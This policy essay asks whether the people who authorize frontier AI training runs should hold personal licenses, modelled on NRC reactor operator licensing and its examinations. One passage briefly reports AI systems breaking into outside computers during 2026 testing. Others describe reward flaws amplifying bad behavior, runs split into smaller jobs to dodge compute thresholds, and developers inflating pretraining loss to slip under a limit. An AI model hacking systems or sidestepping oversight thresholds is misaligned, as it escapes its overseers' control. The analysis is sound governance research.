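# Reactor operator licenses as a model for licensing the people who launch frontier AI training runs

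## Reactor operators and the people who start training runs

In the United States, a person who works the controls of a nuclear reactor must hold an individual license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civilian reactors, issues these licenses after an examination and can revoke them. About 3,600 people hold active licenses at power reactors and another 350 at research and test reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*.

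A frontier training run is one or more linked computing jobs that train one of the most capable AI models. It can occupy hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks, and some policy writers worry that the resulting models could do severe harm. An authorizer is anyone inside the company who approves the start of the run, its continuation, its resumption after trouble, or the release of the finished model. Reactor licensing is one existing way to hold an individual, and not only the employer, accountable for running a hazardous machine.

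### Two licenses for one reactor

The company needs a license first. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may possess or use a reactor without one, with a few exceptions that *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, a summary by the legal publisher ELR, mentions briefly. The company that holds this license, called the facility licensee, runs the plant and employs the people in the control room.

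Those people need licenses of their own because of section 107 of the same Act (42 U.S.C. 2137), which requires the Commission to "prescribe uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators", to determine what qualifications they need, to issue the licenses, and to suspend a license for a violation of the Act or its rules whenever the Commission thinks suspension desirable. Because the conditions are uniform, a utility may train its operators and vouch for them, but it cannot set its own minimum standard for who is fit to run its reactor.

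The NRC wrote Part 55 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operators' Licenses*, to carry out section 107. It creates two kinds of license. An operator may manipulate the controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. A senior operator may also direct the licensed work of operators. Part 55 has a short list of exemptions. For example, a trainee may work the controls under the direction and in the presence of a license holder.

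As a condition of the plant's license, the NRC requires the company to let only licensed operators, licensed senior operators, and people exempt under Part 55 manipulate the controls. If anyone else does so, both that person and the company have broken the rules, and the company risks losing its permission to run the plant.

The holder of an individual license cannot transfer it, and it covers only one facility and the controls that the license specifies, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*. It expires after six years, or sooner if the holder leaves the job, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* explains. A senior operator with twenty years at one plant has to qualify again after moving to another. The license therefore certifies that a person can run a specific machine, and it is much less portable than a medical or law license.

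This system is changing. In March 2026 the NRC unveiled Part 53, a new licensing framework open to any reactor design, which was due to take effect 30 days after its planned publication on April 3 (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Part 53 adds a "generally licensed reactor operator" to the two older kinds. A general license covers everyone who meets the conditions stated in a rule, so operators at some new reactors may not have to apply individually. In September the agency also proposed to "add flexibility" to the licensing of control-room staff as part of a broad overhaul, which was awaiting public comment when *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described it. Part 55 as it stood in July 2026 remains the fullest and most demanding version of the model.

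### What reactivity is

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The chain reaction sustains itself when fission releases exactly as many neutrons as are absorbed in the core or escape from it. Engineers then call the reactor critical, and the NRC's *Criticality* (2007) gives ordinary operation as the example. Reactivity is the departure from that balance. If *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, then reactivity is ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*. At *k* = 1, reactivity is zero and power holds steady. Power climbs when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators change reactivity by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, or by changing the amount of boron in the cooling water. Fresh fuel starts with more reactivity than the reactor needs, to make up for later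 burnup, and the European Nuclear Society's *excess reactivity* notes that the rods and the boron hold this surplus down. So an operator's actions raise or lower a single physical quantity, and instruments in the control room show the effect on power.

### How a training run starts

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides frontier model development into three stages: acquiring and setting up hardware, training the model, and deploying it. Different companies may control different stages. The developer is the company that trains the model. The compute facility, a data center or cluster large enough for the job, may belong to the developer or to a cloud provider, and Smith's example was OpenAI training its models on Microsoft's hardware. One facility licensee is normally responsible for both a reactor and its operators, but in AI the person who approves a run and the person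 who controls the chips can work for different firms.

A new model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. In the main stage, pretraining, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, which engineers call the loss. Developers make most of the important choices before pretraining begins. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that publishes open models, opens with the question of whether the developer should train a model at all. It then advises teams to copy a proven design, test each change on small runs, and adopt only changes that have shown a benefit. Small tests can mislead, and Hugging Face restarted one of its runs after a trillion tokens.

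The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has published an unusually full record of this work. The leading companies have more capable models but disclose much less. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team released logs from 58 training runs, which produced six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team chose a data mixture heavy in web text after predicting how models trained on different mixtures would score on benchmarks at full scale. It chose the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters, by fitting a rule to experiments on smaller models. It set the amount of text per step at about 34 million tokens.

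The K2 Team's servers each hold eight Nvidia H200 processors. Because the cluster also serves other users, the team submits training runs to scheduling software called Slurm under special accounts with their own priority levels. A small in-house program wraps Slurm and offers three commands, which submit a run, terminate it, or recover it from its last valid saved state. After months of preparation, the team starts training a model with a single command.

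Starting a run is also quicker than keeping it going. Foreman's (2026) course at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, allotted about 30 minutes to starting a run and 60 to keeping it going. Hundreds of processors have to work in lockstep, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) treats interruptions and restarts as expected events. It cites a 102-billion-parameter model whose initialization took more than eight hours because of a data-loading fault.

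### Watching, stopping and resuming

During the run, engineers and monitoring programs watch a few numbers. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's account of its previous model, lists three: sudden jumps in the loss, the size of the adjustments at each step, and the overall size of the parameters. For *K2-Horizon*, the team automated part of this work. Every 30 minutes, a monitor reads the last 35 minutes of loss values. If the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 on at least one, the monitor restarts the run from a checkpoint, a copy saved about every 250 steps.

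The monitor cannot handle every failure. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and repeatedly failed at almost the same place, until a rewind to step 196,000 got it past that point. Soon afterward, the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a deeper rewind to step 200,000 worked. The team deliberately set no limit on these repeats, because repeated failure at one step signals that an engineer should step in and decide how far to go back. The largest model went through 40 of these deeper rewinds during pretraining.

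*K2-Horizon* distinguishes automatic restarts, which are routine, from interventions, which are deliberate human changes to a run's settings, data or code. Approving every restart would be close to clerical work for a licensed authorizer, but approving an intervention would not. Partway through pretraining, for example, the team changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's accumulated state and continued from the existing parameters. Whether that counts as continuing a run or starting a new one would matter a good deal to anyone drafting a license requirement.

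### Later stages and release

Pretraining uses most of the computing power, but the model's abilities keep changing afterward. The K2 Team followed pretraining with mid-training, which used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and lengthened the text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to about half a million. The team tested the model after each of four steps, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 70.7 after the first step to 84.9 after the last. The three steps that produced this gain used roughly 5 percent of all the tokens in pretraining and mid-training together. A single approval at launch would cover nearly all the computation but would come before those gains appeared.

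A model's abilities can also change without a matching change in the loss. During mid-training of a smaller K2 model, scores on one knowledge test dropped by about 28 percentage points and then recovered by the next check, with no matching spike in the loss. A reactor operator can see power respond to the controls, but training engineers may not be able to tell what a model can do from the loss, the number they watch most closely, so they have to run separate tests.

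In post-training, the next stage, the K2 Team trained separate versions of the model by trial and error for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged them in a few minutes and trained the result further on worked examples. For the largest model this took 13.3 days. The team then prepared the model for efficient use and checked it for safety before release. A developer can offer the finished model through a website and keep some control over it, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. Smith points out that users can modify a published model and that the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. He also warns against applying all the rules at deployment, because a competing country could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster during training.

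### Who takes part, and who answers

Research leads usually choose the design, the data and the settings, and argue for the run. Infrastructure engineers launch it and keep it running. Cluster staff, or the cloud provider's staff, allocate the chips and repair the machines. Safety reviewers test the model, sometimes during training and more often before release. Executives commit the money and, at a large company, are likely to make the final decision on a release. The core group can be very small. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Companies divide these jobs differently, and the engineer who types the command may have had no say in whether the run should happen.

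Congress faced a version of this problem in June 1980, fifteen months after the Three Mile Island accident, when it directed the NRC to study whether to license plant managers and the senior company officers responsible for operations, as well as the people at the controls. The order appears as a note to section 107 in the U.S. Code. As of July 2026, Part 55 still provided for only two kinds of license holder, the operator and the senior operator. An executive who presses for a reactor to stay at full power needs no license under Part 55, as long as he or she neither touches the controls nor directs the operators' licensed work. An AI authorizer may well be more like that executive than like the operator.

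Federal law requires reactor operators to hold a personal license, apart from narrow exemptions and the newer general license. AI staff appear to face no equivalent requirement, though this is hard to confirm for every jurisdiction. Smith would have regulators license the data center, the development of the model and its deployment, but companies would hold all three licenses, not named employees. His article is a proposal from January 2024, so it is weak evidence of what any country's law now requires, but it shows where one detailed scheme placed responsibility. Should the person who authorizes a frontier training run also hold a personal license that a regulator can revoke?

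## Which people would need a license

A regulator must identify authorizers before it can license them. The NRC decides who needs a reactor operator license by what a person does in the control room, and job titles hardly matter.

### The line in Part 55

Section 55.2 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers anyone who manipulates the controls of a licensed reactor and anyone the company designates to direct an operator's licensed work. Section 55.3 requires these people to have a license from the Commission before they do either job. Who counts as manipulating the controls depends on section 55.4, which limits the controls to equipment whose manipulation "directly affects" reactivity or power.

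The word "directly" keeps the group small. An operator who drives a control rod into the core is manipulating the controls, because the rod's movement changes reactivity without a further decision by anyone. A mechanic who accidentally shuts the wrong valve or a manager who asks for more output may also change reactor power, but neither is manipulating the controls. The newer Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations has separate provisions for equipment other than the controls and for automated load following, in which a plant adjusts its own output to match demand.

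A supervisor who tells an operator to insert a rod needs a senior operator's license, even without touching the controls. Part 55 also distinguishes holding a license from using one. To count as "actively performing" the job, a person must have a position on the shift crew that requires a license, carry out its duties and be responsible for them. A vice president who holds a license but never works a shift does not count.

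The general exemptions in section 55.13 are narrow. A student may work the controls of a research or training reactor as part of a course, and a trainee at a plant may work that plant's controls within a program the Commission has approved. In both cases a license holder must direct the work and be present. The remaining exemption covers people who load or unload fuel, and it requires a senior operator to direct them and be present. The NRC therefore lets unlicensed people do work that affects reactivity if a senior operator supervises them in person. The Commission can also exempt an individual if the law allows it, the exemption doesn't endanger life or property, and it serves the public interest.

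### Who must be on shift

The NRC also sets a minimum crew, because keeping unlicensed people away from the controls would mean little if the control room were empty. In interim criteria from 1980, the NRC required one senior operator in the control room at all times, except in cold shutdown, when the reactor is off and cooled down. A site with a single operating unit therefore needed at least two senior operators on duty, because the shift supervisor had to be free to walk around the plant. The number of operators under them depended on the number of units and the state of each.

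In July 1983 the agency replaced this with a permanent rule, now section 50.54(m), which requires every nuclear power unit to have a minimum number of operators and senior operators on shift at all times, for emergencies as well as normal running. NRC staff recount this history in guidance for Part 53, which takes a looser approach. Under Part 53, a company proposes its own staffing plan, and NRC staff judge whether the crew suits the plant's design and the operators' workload. The plan must also explain how the crew will get help from an engineer, in any plant condition, when something happens that their procedures and training do not cover.

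An AI rule could copy the reactor rules' ban on unlicensed people but omit their minimum crew requirement. Training runs continue through nights and weekends, and the K2 Team's experience with repeated failures at the same step shows that a run sometimes needs a person with judgment at short notice. If only a license holder may approve a change, one has to be on call for as long as the run lasts.

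### Why the line holds for reactors

A reactor has a small number of physical controls in one room, so an inspector can list them and ask who was operating them on a given night.

The closest thing in AI to a reactor's controls is the scheduling software that allocates chips. If the aim is to control how much computing goes into a model, then the K2 Team's commands for submitting, terminating and recovering a run are the controls. A license rule could fit them quite well, because they are discrete and the software can log who used them.

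But computing matters to the public only because of what the model can do afterward, and a much larger group of people affects that. Some pick the data, and others write the rewards for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic runs thousands of these task environments, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, warned in December 2026 that a flaw in a single reward can amplify bad behavior under heavy optimization, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). If the legal test were "directly affects what the model does", everyone who wrote one of those rewards would need a license, which could mean hundreds of people, many of them junior.

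A regulator therefore has to license only the few people whose approval the job requires. Their role is closer to that of a senior operator, who directs the work, than to that of an operator, who manipulates the controls.

### Seven decisions

The table lists the decisions that could need an authorizer. Companies disclose little about who approves each decision, so the middle column is partly inference from the K2 Team's records and executives' public statements.

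| Decision | Who probably makes it now | Could one person be named? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | Executives, on a research lead's proposal | Yes |
| Resume a run | Monitoring software or an engineer | Yes, for the unusual cases |
| Change a run partway | Researchers and engineers | Yes for large changes, hardly for small ones |
| Stop a run | Engineers with access, or executives | Yes, but there is little reason to restrict it |
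| Give a model tools or internet access | Whoever sets up the test or training environment | Yes, for connections outside the company |
| Deploy a model inside the company | Research leaders and executives | Yes |
| Release a model | Executives, after safety testing | Yes |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosing that the company had recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security around the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. So there is an identifiable moment when a company decides to start, and senior people treat it as important. But Amodei wrote "we" and named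 nobody. A licensing rule would require a named person to sign for the decision, which looks feasible for something that happens a few times a year. Amodei also called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which gives some idea of the pressure the signer would face.

Changes made partway through a training run are harder to classify. One named person could approve a decision like the K2 Team's to alter the data mixture and discard the optimizer's state. That person could not approve adjustments to individual rewards among thousands, unless they approved the set of environments as a whole and relied on other people to check each one. They would then be certifying a review process and would know little about the individual rewards.

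Stopping a training run should probably not require a license. In an emergency, a senior reactor operator has the authority to act against the plant's own license conditions. A training run is much simpler to halt, because the team loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Anyone who sees something alarming should be able to stop the run. Restarting it should require a license holder if a person stopped it out of worry about the model, but not if it stopped because a chip failed.

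A licensing rule could easily overlook the people who give AI systems tools and internet access, because they may be engineers setting up a test. In 2026 AI systems broke into outside computers during testing, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the case involving OpenAI. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower law, and state senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake. A license required only for starting training runs and releasing models would leave a similar gap, since it would not cover granting tools or internet access. Granting internet access is the AI decision that looks most like operating a reactor control, because the connection between a test environment and the public internet is a network setting that is either open or closed, and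 a company can give one person the job of opening it.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was the strongest in internal use. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4. Staff were therefore using a model well ahead of anything the public had, and a license tied to release would not yet have applied to it. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period of some days after a new model finishes training, before the company uses it for AI research. Somebody would have to decide when that period ended, and that person would be an obvious candidate for a license.

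Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like an employee's, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. They could check an authorizer's judgment at this point, but they would be poor authorizers because a company could then blame them for its own decision.

Companies at least have written procedures for releasing models. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as guidelines for when to test for dangerous capabilities and how the results inform decisions about development and deployment. The developer names these capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic training make and use biological weapons. Anthropic has also given one person the title of Responsible Scaling Officer, and a regulator would naturally start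 with an officer like that.

The officer's job title does little to settle who needs a license. If the officer writes the risk assessment but the chief executive makes the decision, licensing the officer would certify the adviser and leave the person who directs the work without a license, which is the reverse of how Part 55 treats a control room. The company could fix this by requiring the officer's approval for each run and having the scheduling software block any run that lacks it. Or the regulator could license the chief executive. The regulator should ask whose refusal would keep a run from starting, and check the answer against cases where someone did refuse.

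### Is every restart a launch?

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 278 hours, or 11.6 days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If a hardware or software fault interrupted the job every three hours, it would have to be restarted about 93 times.

If each restart counted as a launch and waited half an hour for an authorizer, the waiting would add more than 46 hours to the run. At 10^20 operations a second, the idle chips could have done about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to train another large model. The authorizer would get about eight requests a day, at all hours and nearly all about broken machines, and would probably end up approving everything. If faults came once a day, there would be only 11 or 12 restarts and the delay would hardly matter, but the authorizer would still learn almost nothing about the model from the approvals.

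A rule that exempted all restarts would miss decisions that call for an engineer's judgment, such as the K2 Team's 40 deeper rewinds. A few license holders could share that work over a whole pretraining run.

The initial approval should cover ordinary restarts within set limits. Software could resume the run from its latest checkpoint as long as the code, data and settings had not changed. An authorizer would have to approve any rewind past a certain number of steps, any change to the settings, and any resumption after a person had stopped the run because of how the model behaved. The company would have to write these limits down before the run started, when there was no pressure yet to get the chips working again.

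### Where to set the threshold

Part 55 has no minimum reactor size, so operators at small research reactors need licenses, and a utility cannot avoid the requirement by running at low power. An AI rule needs a threshold because students and small companies train models every day. Legislators have mostly based theirs on the number of computing operations used in training, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26.

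According to 机器之心, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. A license required only for people who authorize runs above 10^26 would not have been needed for most of that year's Claude models. Kaplan also wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above that threshold, even with no limit on its own pace of research. Computing power would still matter, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it, but the size of any one run would become less and less informative.

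In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that the figure includes training after pretraining, and worries that agreements built on monitoring computing power have become much weaker. Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and guessed that one of them used roughly 3 × 10^26. If so, a 10^26 rule would still cover the largest runs. But it would miss many important ones, and a company that knew the threshold could plan around it.

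The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, and *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, uses the same number for its training license. The 100,000-chip cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Many more runs would then need an authorizer, including some far from the frontier, and the threshold would have to be lowered again as training methods improved.

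Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, adopting common limits and not crossing each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called the loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and the later o3 was only slightly lower at 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

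The other drawbacks come from how companies would respond to a limit. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. A cap on pretraining alone would also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the figures for OpenAI's models are hard to dispute.

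Kaplan would rather track several things together, including capability scores after training. That approach suits pacing better than licensing, because an authorizer needs to know whether a run requires a license before it starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. The number of operations is poor evidence of danger, but the company knows it in advance to within a small margin. A workable rule might combine a low threshold with the developer's record, so that a company that had already built a frontier model would need an authorizer for any run above 10^25 operations, while a university could do larger runs without one. The regulator could use test results for internal deployment and release, because the model exists by then.

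### Split jobs and rented clusters

If every restart counts as a new job, a large run can fall below the thresholds. Three hours of work on the example cluster comes to about 10^24 operations, so a 10^26 run that restarts every three hours would become 93 jobs, none of which reaches even the lower threshold. A company could also divide the run on purpose into eleven jobs of about 25 hours, each under 10^25, and produce the same model by continuing from the saved checkpoint each time.

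Counting operations by model would avoid this. Each new job's total would include the operations already used to train the parameters it starts from, and an authorizer would have to approve the job that took the total over the threshold. This would also cover small stages with large effects, such as the K2 Team's mid-training, and the merging of separately trained versions.

Inheritance causes problems, however, once a model's parameters are public. A graduate student who downloads a published frontier model and trains it for an afternoon would inherit the developer's entire total and, on a strict reading, would need a license. But if the rule ignored the inherited total, a company could publish one team's model and have an affiliate finish training it. A second, smaller threshold for new training on somebody else's published model would probably handle most cases, though it would give companies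 another threshold to plan around.

When a developer rents a cluster, it is unclear which firm employs the authorizer. An applicant for a reactor operator's license needs the company that runs the plant to request the examination, but a developer training on a cloud provider's chips has no equivalent sponsor. ControlAI would license the two firms separately. Developers would need a training license, and cloud services and data centers above 10^17 operations a second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. The threshold for a compute license is very low, equal to only a hundred of the chips in the example. A cluster that small would need more than three years to reach 10^25 operations alone, but a hundred of them could do it in 11.6 days if a developer could make them work together, which is a reason to set the threshold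 low.

These would be licenses for companies, and a personal license could be added to them. The person deciding whether to train works for the developer, so the person who authorizes the run should too. The provider would then have a duty, like a reactor owner's under its plant license, to refuse a very large allocation of chips unless the customer had named a license holder for the job. The provider's staff would not need an AI license, but they would need a way to check one and a record of which customer used which chips, so that a developer could not split a single run across several providers without anyone adding up the total.

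### Jobs that AI agents submit

Licensing the people who launch training runs assumes that a person starts each run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though those systems cannot yet design and build their own successors. An AI agent that runs experiments has to submit computing jobs, and some of those jobs are training runs.

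Part 55 licenses individuals and requires a medical examination, so it does not suit software. The nearest precedent for an AI agent in the reactor rules is probably the trainee, who may work the controls without a license under the direction and in the presence of someone who has one. A license holder could direct an agent by setting its task and limits, but could not supervise it in person as it submits hundreds of jobs overnight, and would mostly see a list of them the next morning.

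Automated load following, in which a machine changes the reactor's power by itself, may be a better comparison. The regulator is concerned with the limits on those changes and who is responsible for them. Similarly, an AI agent could have its own account on the scheduler with a fixed allowance, and any job beyond the allowance would wait for an authorizer. The allowance would have to be cumulative. Under a per-job cap of 1,000 chips for one day, each job would use at most one percent of the example cluster, but about 116 jobs at the cap would add up to 10^25 operations. An agent could reach that total without any single job looking unusual and without intending to evade the rule.

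The license holder would then be approving a budget, with only a general idea of what the agent will do with it. How much responsibility a person can fairly bear depends on how well the company oversees its agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures. A regulator could use the oversight measure to set the agents' budget, and lower it at any company where people review only a small part of what the agents do.

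## Examinations and simulators

Once a regulator has decided who needs a license, it has to find out whether those people can do the job. The NRC gives reactor operators a written examination and an operating test, both specific to the plant where the applicant will work. A trainee with an engineering degree who wants to become a senior operator at her employer's plant without first serving as an operator must also take both.

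### The application

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant for a senior operator license cannot take the examination unless the company that will employ her asks the NRC in writing to examine her. The company must also certify that she has finished its training, that she is medically fit, and that it needs a senior operator for specific duties. A well-qualified engineer whom no plant wants to hire therefore cannot get a license, whereas a law graduate can usually take a bar examination without a job.

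Part 55 also requires an applicant to perform at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power. She may do them on the reactor, under supervision, or on a plant-referenced simulator, a working copy of that plant's control room driven by computer models. If she uses the simulator, its models must match the reactor's most recent fuel load, and she must complete the manipulations without exceptions to the procedures.

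NRC guidance used to specify that license applicants spend three months as an extra person on a working shift, but since 2022 it has let plants with accredited training programs set the length. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) covered 52 examinations and found one plant that had cut the time to six weeks, or at least 240 hours. Without more documents, NRC staff could not tell whether the plant had followed its own method for designing training.

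### The written examination

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) sets the rules for the tests. Its twelfth revision has governed examinations since March 2022. Applicants for an operator license answer 75 multiple-choice questions, and applicants for a senior operator license answer 25 more.

Part 55 lists 14 subject areas for operators. They include reactor theory, heat transfer, the design of the core and cooling systems, the control and emergency systems and how they fail, radiation protection, and the plant's procedures. Senior applicants must know seven further areas:

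- the conditions of the plant's license
- its operating limits and the reasons for them
- the procedures for getting design and operating changes approved
- radiation hazards
- choosing the right procedure for the state of the plant
- fuel loading and other effects on reactivity
- fuel handling

Examination writers must follow a fixed plan and draw topics at random from a catalog of the knowledge and abilities operators need.

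| Part of the examination | Operator questions | Senior-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
| General knowledge, such as radiation control and emergency procedures | 6 | 7 |
| Reactor theory and thermodynamics | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

A question belongs in the senior section only if it requires more than an operator's ordinary knowledge. For example, one plant's rules require staff to stop moving spent fuel immediately if the water covering it falls too low, but the rule's documented basis allows them to finish moving a fuel assembly to a safe position first. An applicant who knows only the rule would leave the assembly suspended.

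An operator needs 80 percent to pass, or 60 of the 75 questions. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, a senior applicant needs 80 percent overall on the 100 questions and also 70 percent on the 25 senior-only questions. A senior applicant who answers 70 of the first 75 questions and 17 of the last 25 correctly scores 87 percent overall but fails, because 17 out of 25 is 68 percent. The second pass mark prevents an operator from becoming a supervisor on the strength of operating knowledge alone.

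### The operating test

Part 55 lists 13 areas for the operating test, including startup checks, responding to alarms, running the emergency systems, using the emergency plan and working as part of a control room team. The test has two parts, a walkthrough and a simulator test.

In the walkthrough, the trainee performs 15 tasks, mostly in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant. She may consult the plant's procedures but must know certain immediate actions from memory. Some tasks have a time limit, and she fails those if she exceeds it. She must complete at least 12 of the 15 tasks satisfactorily, including at least three of the five on administrative topics.

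The simulator test normally consists of two or three scenarios, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. An instructor plays everyone outside the control room, including plant management. Examiners grade a senior applicant on six competencies, such as diagnosing events and directing the crew. Each competency is divided into weighted factors that start at three points. Examiners deduct one point for an ordinary error, two for a significant error, and all three for a critical error. Deductions for communication errors are smaller. An error is significant if, for example, it causes an avoidable automatic shutdown or an unplanned power change of more than 10 percent. An error is critical if it means failing a task essential to handling the event.

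In the simulator test, a trainee's diagnosis grade is the weighted sum of her scores on four factors, with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. She scores 3 on a factor if she makes no errors and 1 if she makes a significant error. One significant error on the last factor therefore gives her a grade of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.4. A second, on the third factor, lowers the grade to 1.8, and she fails the test because the grade must be above 1.8. Two critical errors anywhere would also fail her, whatever her grades. Errors count even if a colleague corrects them in time. Lowering the reactor's power in a controlled way, as a cautious response to an event, does not count as a significant error.

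Examiners may depart from these rules in either direction, but they must write down their reasons, and the regional office needs written agreement from headquarters before it acts.

### Retakes and pass rates

An applicant who fails can apply again two months after the denial. After a second denial the wait is six months, and after each later denial it is two years. Each reapplication must describe the applicant's additional training, and for the first one the employer must also certify that the applicant is ready. An applicant who passed one part of the exam may ask the NRC not to retest that part, so the trainee who scored 17 out of 25 might not have to repeat the simulator test.

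Few applicants need these provisions, because most pass. The NRC reported that 97.1 percent of applicants passed between April 2022 and June 2024; 97.5 percent passed the written examination and 99.7 percent passed the operating test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends* reports a higher failure rate, about 6 percent, for 2007 to 2022, when 6,769 first-time applicants passed and 449 failed. Of the failures, 345 were on the written examination and 104 on the operating test.

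Plants give their trainees a screening examination at or near the end of the class, and they have little reason to request an NRC examination for someone likely to fail it. They probably screen out many of the weaker candidates before the federal test. The published pass rates do not capture this screening, so high rates do not show that the tests are easy.

### Moving the fundamentals into the plant examination

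Until September 2021, the NRC ran a separate examination on generic fundamentals, which covered reactor theory, thermodynamics, and how components like valves and pumps work. The twelfth revision of its examination standards dropped this test and moved fundamentals questions into each plant's written examination. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) attributes the change to industry feedback and concludes that it saved money, simplified scheduling, and made the questions more relevant to operators' work.

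After a formal internal dissent, the NRC added checks on whether operators' grasp of fundamentals was slipping. The 625 applicants examined through September 2023 averaged 87.5 percent on the fundamentals questions. Those who had taken the old examination averaged 88 percent and the others 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 10.7 percent of applicants scored below 70 percent on these questions, which have no separate pass mark. An applicant could miss all six and still pass the examination with 69 out of 75.

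Some writers of the plant examinations reused questions from the old national bank. One reused question, about what a temperature sensor would display if its circuit broke, was based on a simplified circuit from a student guide. The plant's sensors had a more complex circuit and behaved differently, but the examiners learned this only from comments after the test.

### Who writes the tests, and who might cheat

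A power plant may write, supervise and grade the written examination for its own trainees. It may also write the operating test, but NRC examiners administer and grade it. The NRC must approve both in advance, and it writes the examinations itself if a plant asks or if the agency decides not to let the plant write them. In the ten fiscal years to 2022, the agency wrote 35 of 424 examinations. It still writes at least four a year for power plants and all the examinations for research reactors, according to the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025).

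Plants write most of the written examinations, and a company that is short of operators has an obvious interest in making them easy. The results do not suggest that this is common, since more than three times as many people fail the written examination as fail the test that NRC examiners run. But the two are too different for the comparison to prove much.

In 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, it emerged that operators at the plant had cheated on licensing examinations. The Commission issued the present rule against cheating, section 55.49, in April 1999, along with the section that lets plants write their own examinations. The rule forbids applicants, license holders and companies from doing anything that compromises a test. A test counts as compromised if an activity affected its fair and consistent administration, or would have if nobody had noticed. Intent is irrelevant,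 so an instructor who carelessly leaves a draft test on a printer could break the rule.

Under NUREG-1021, company staff who will know an examination's content must sign an agreement before seeing it and again after the test. In between, they may not teach or coach the applicants, or hint at what the examination covers or leaves out. The NRC also discourages plants from trying out the questions on an applicant's supervisors or coworkers. If a test leaks, the agency can cancel it, void the results, or suspend or revoke licenses.

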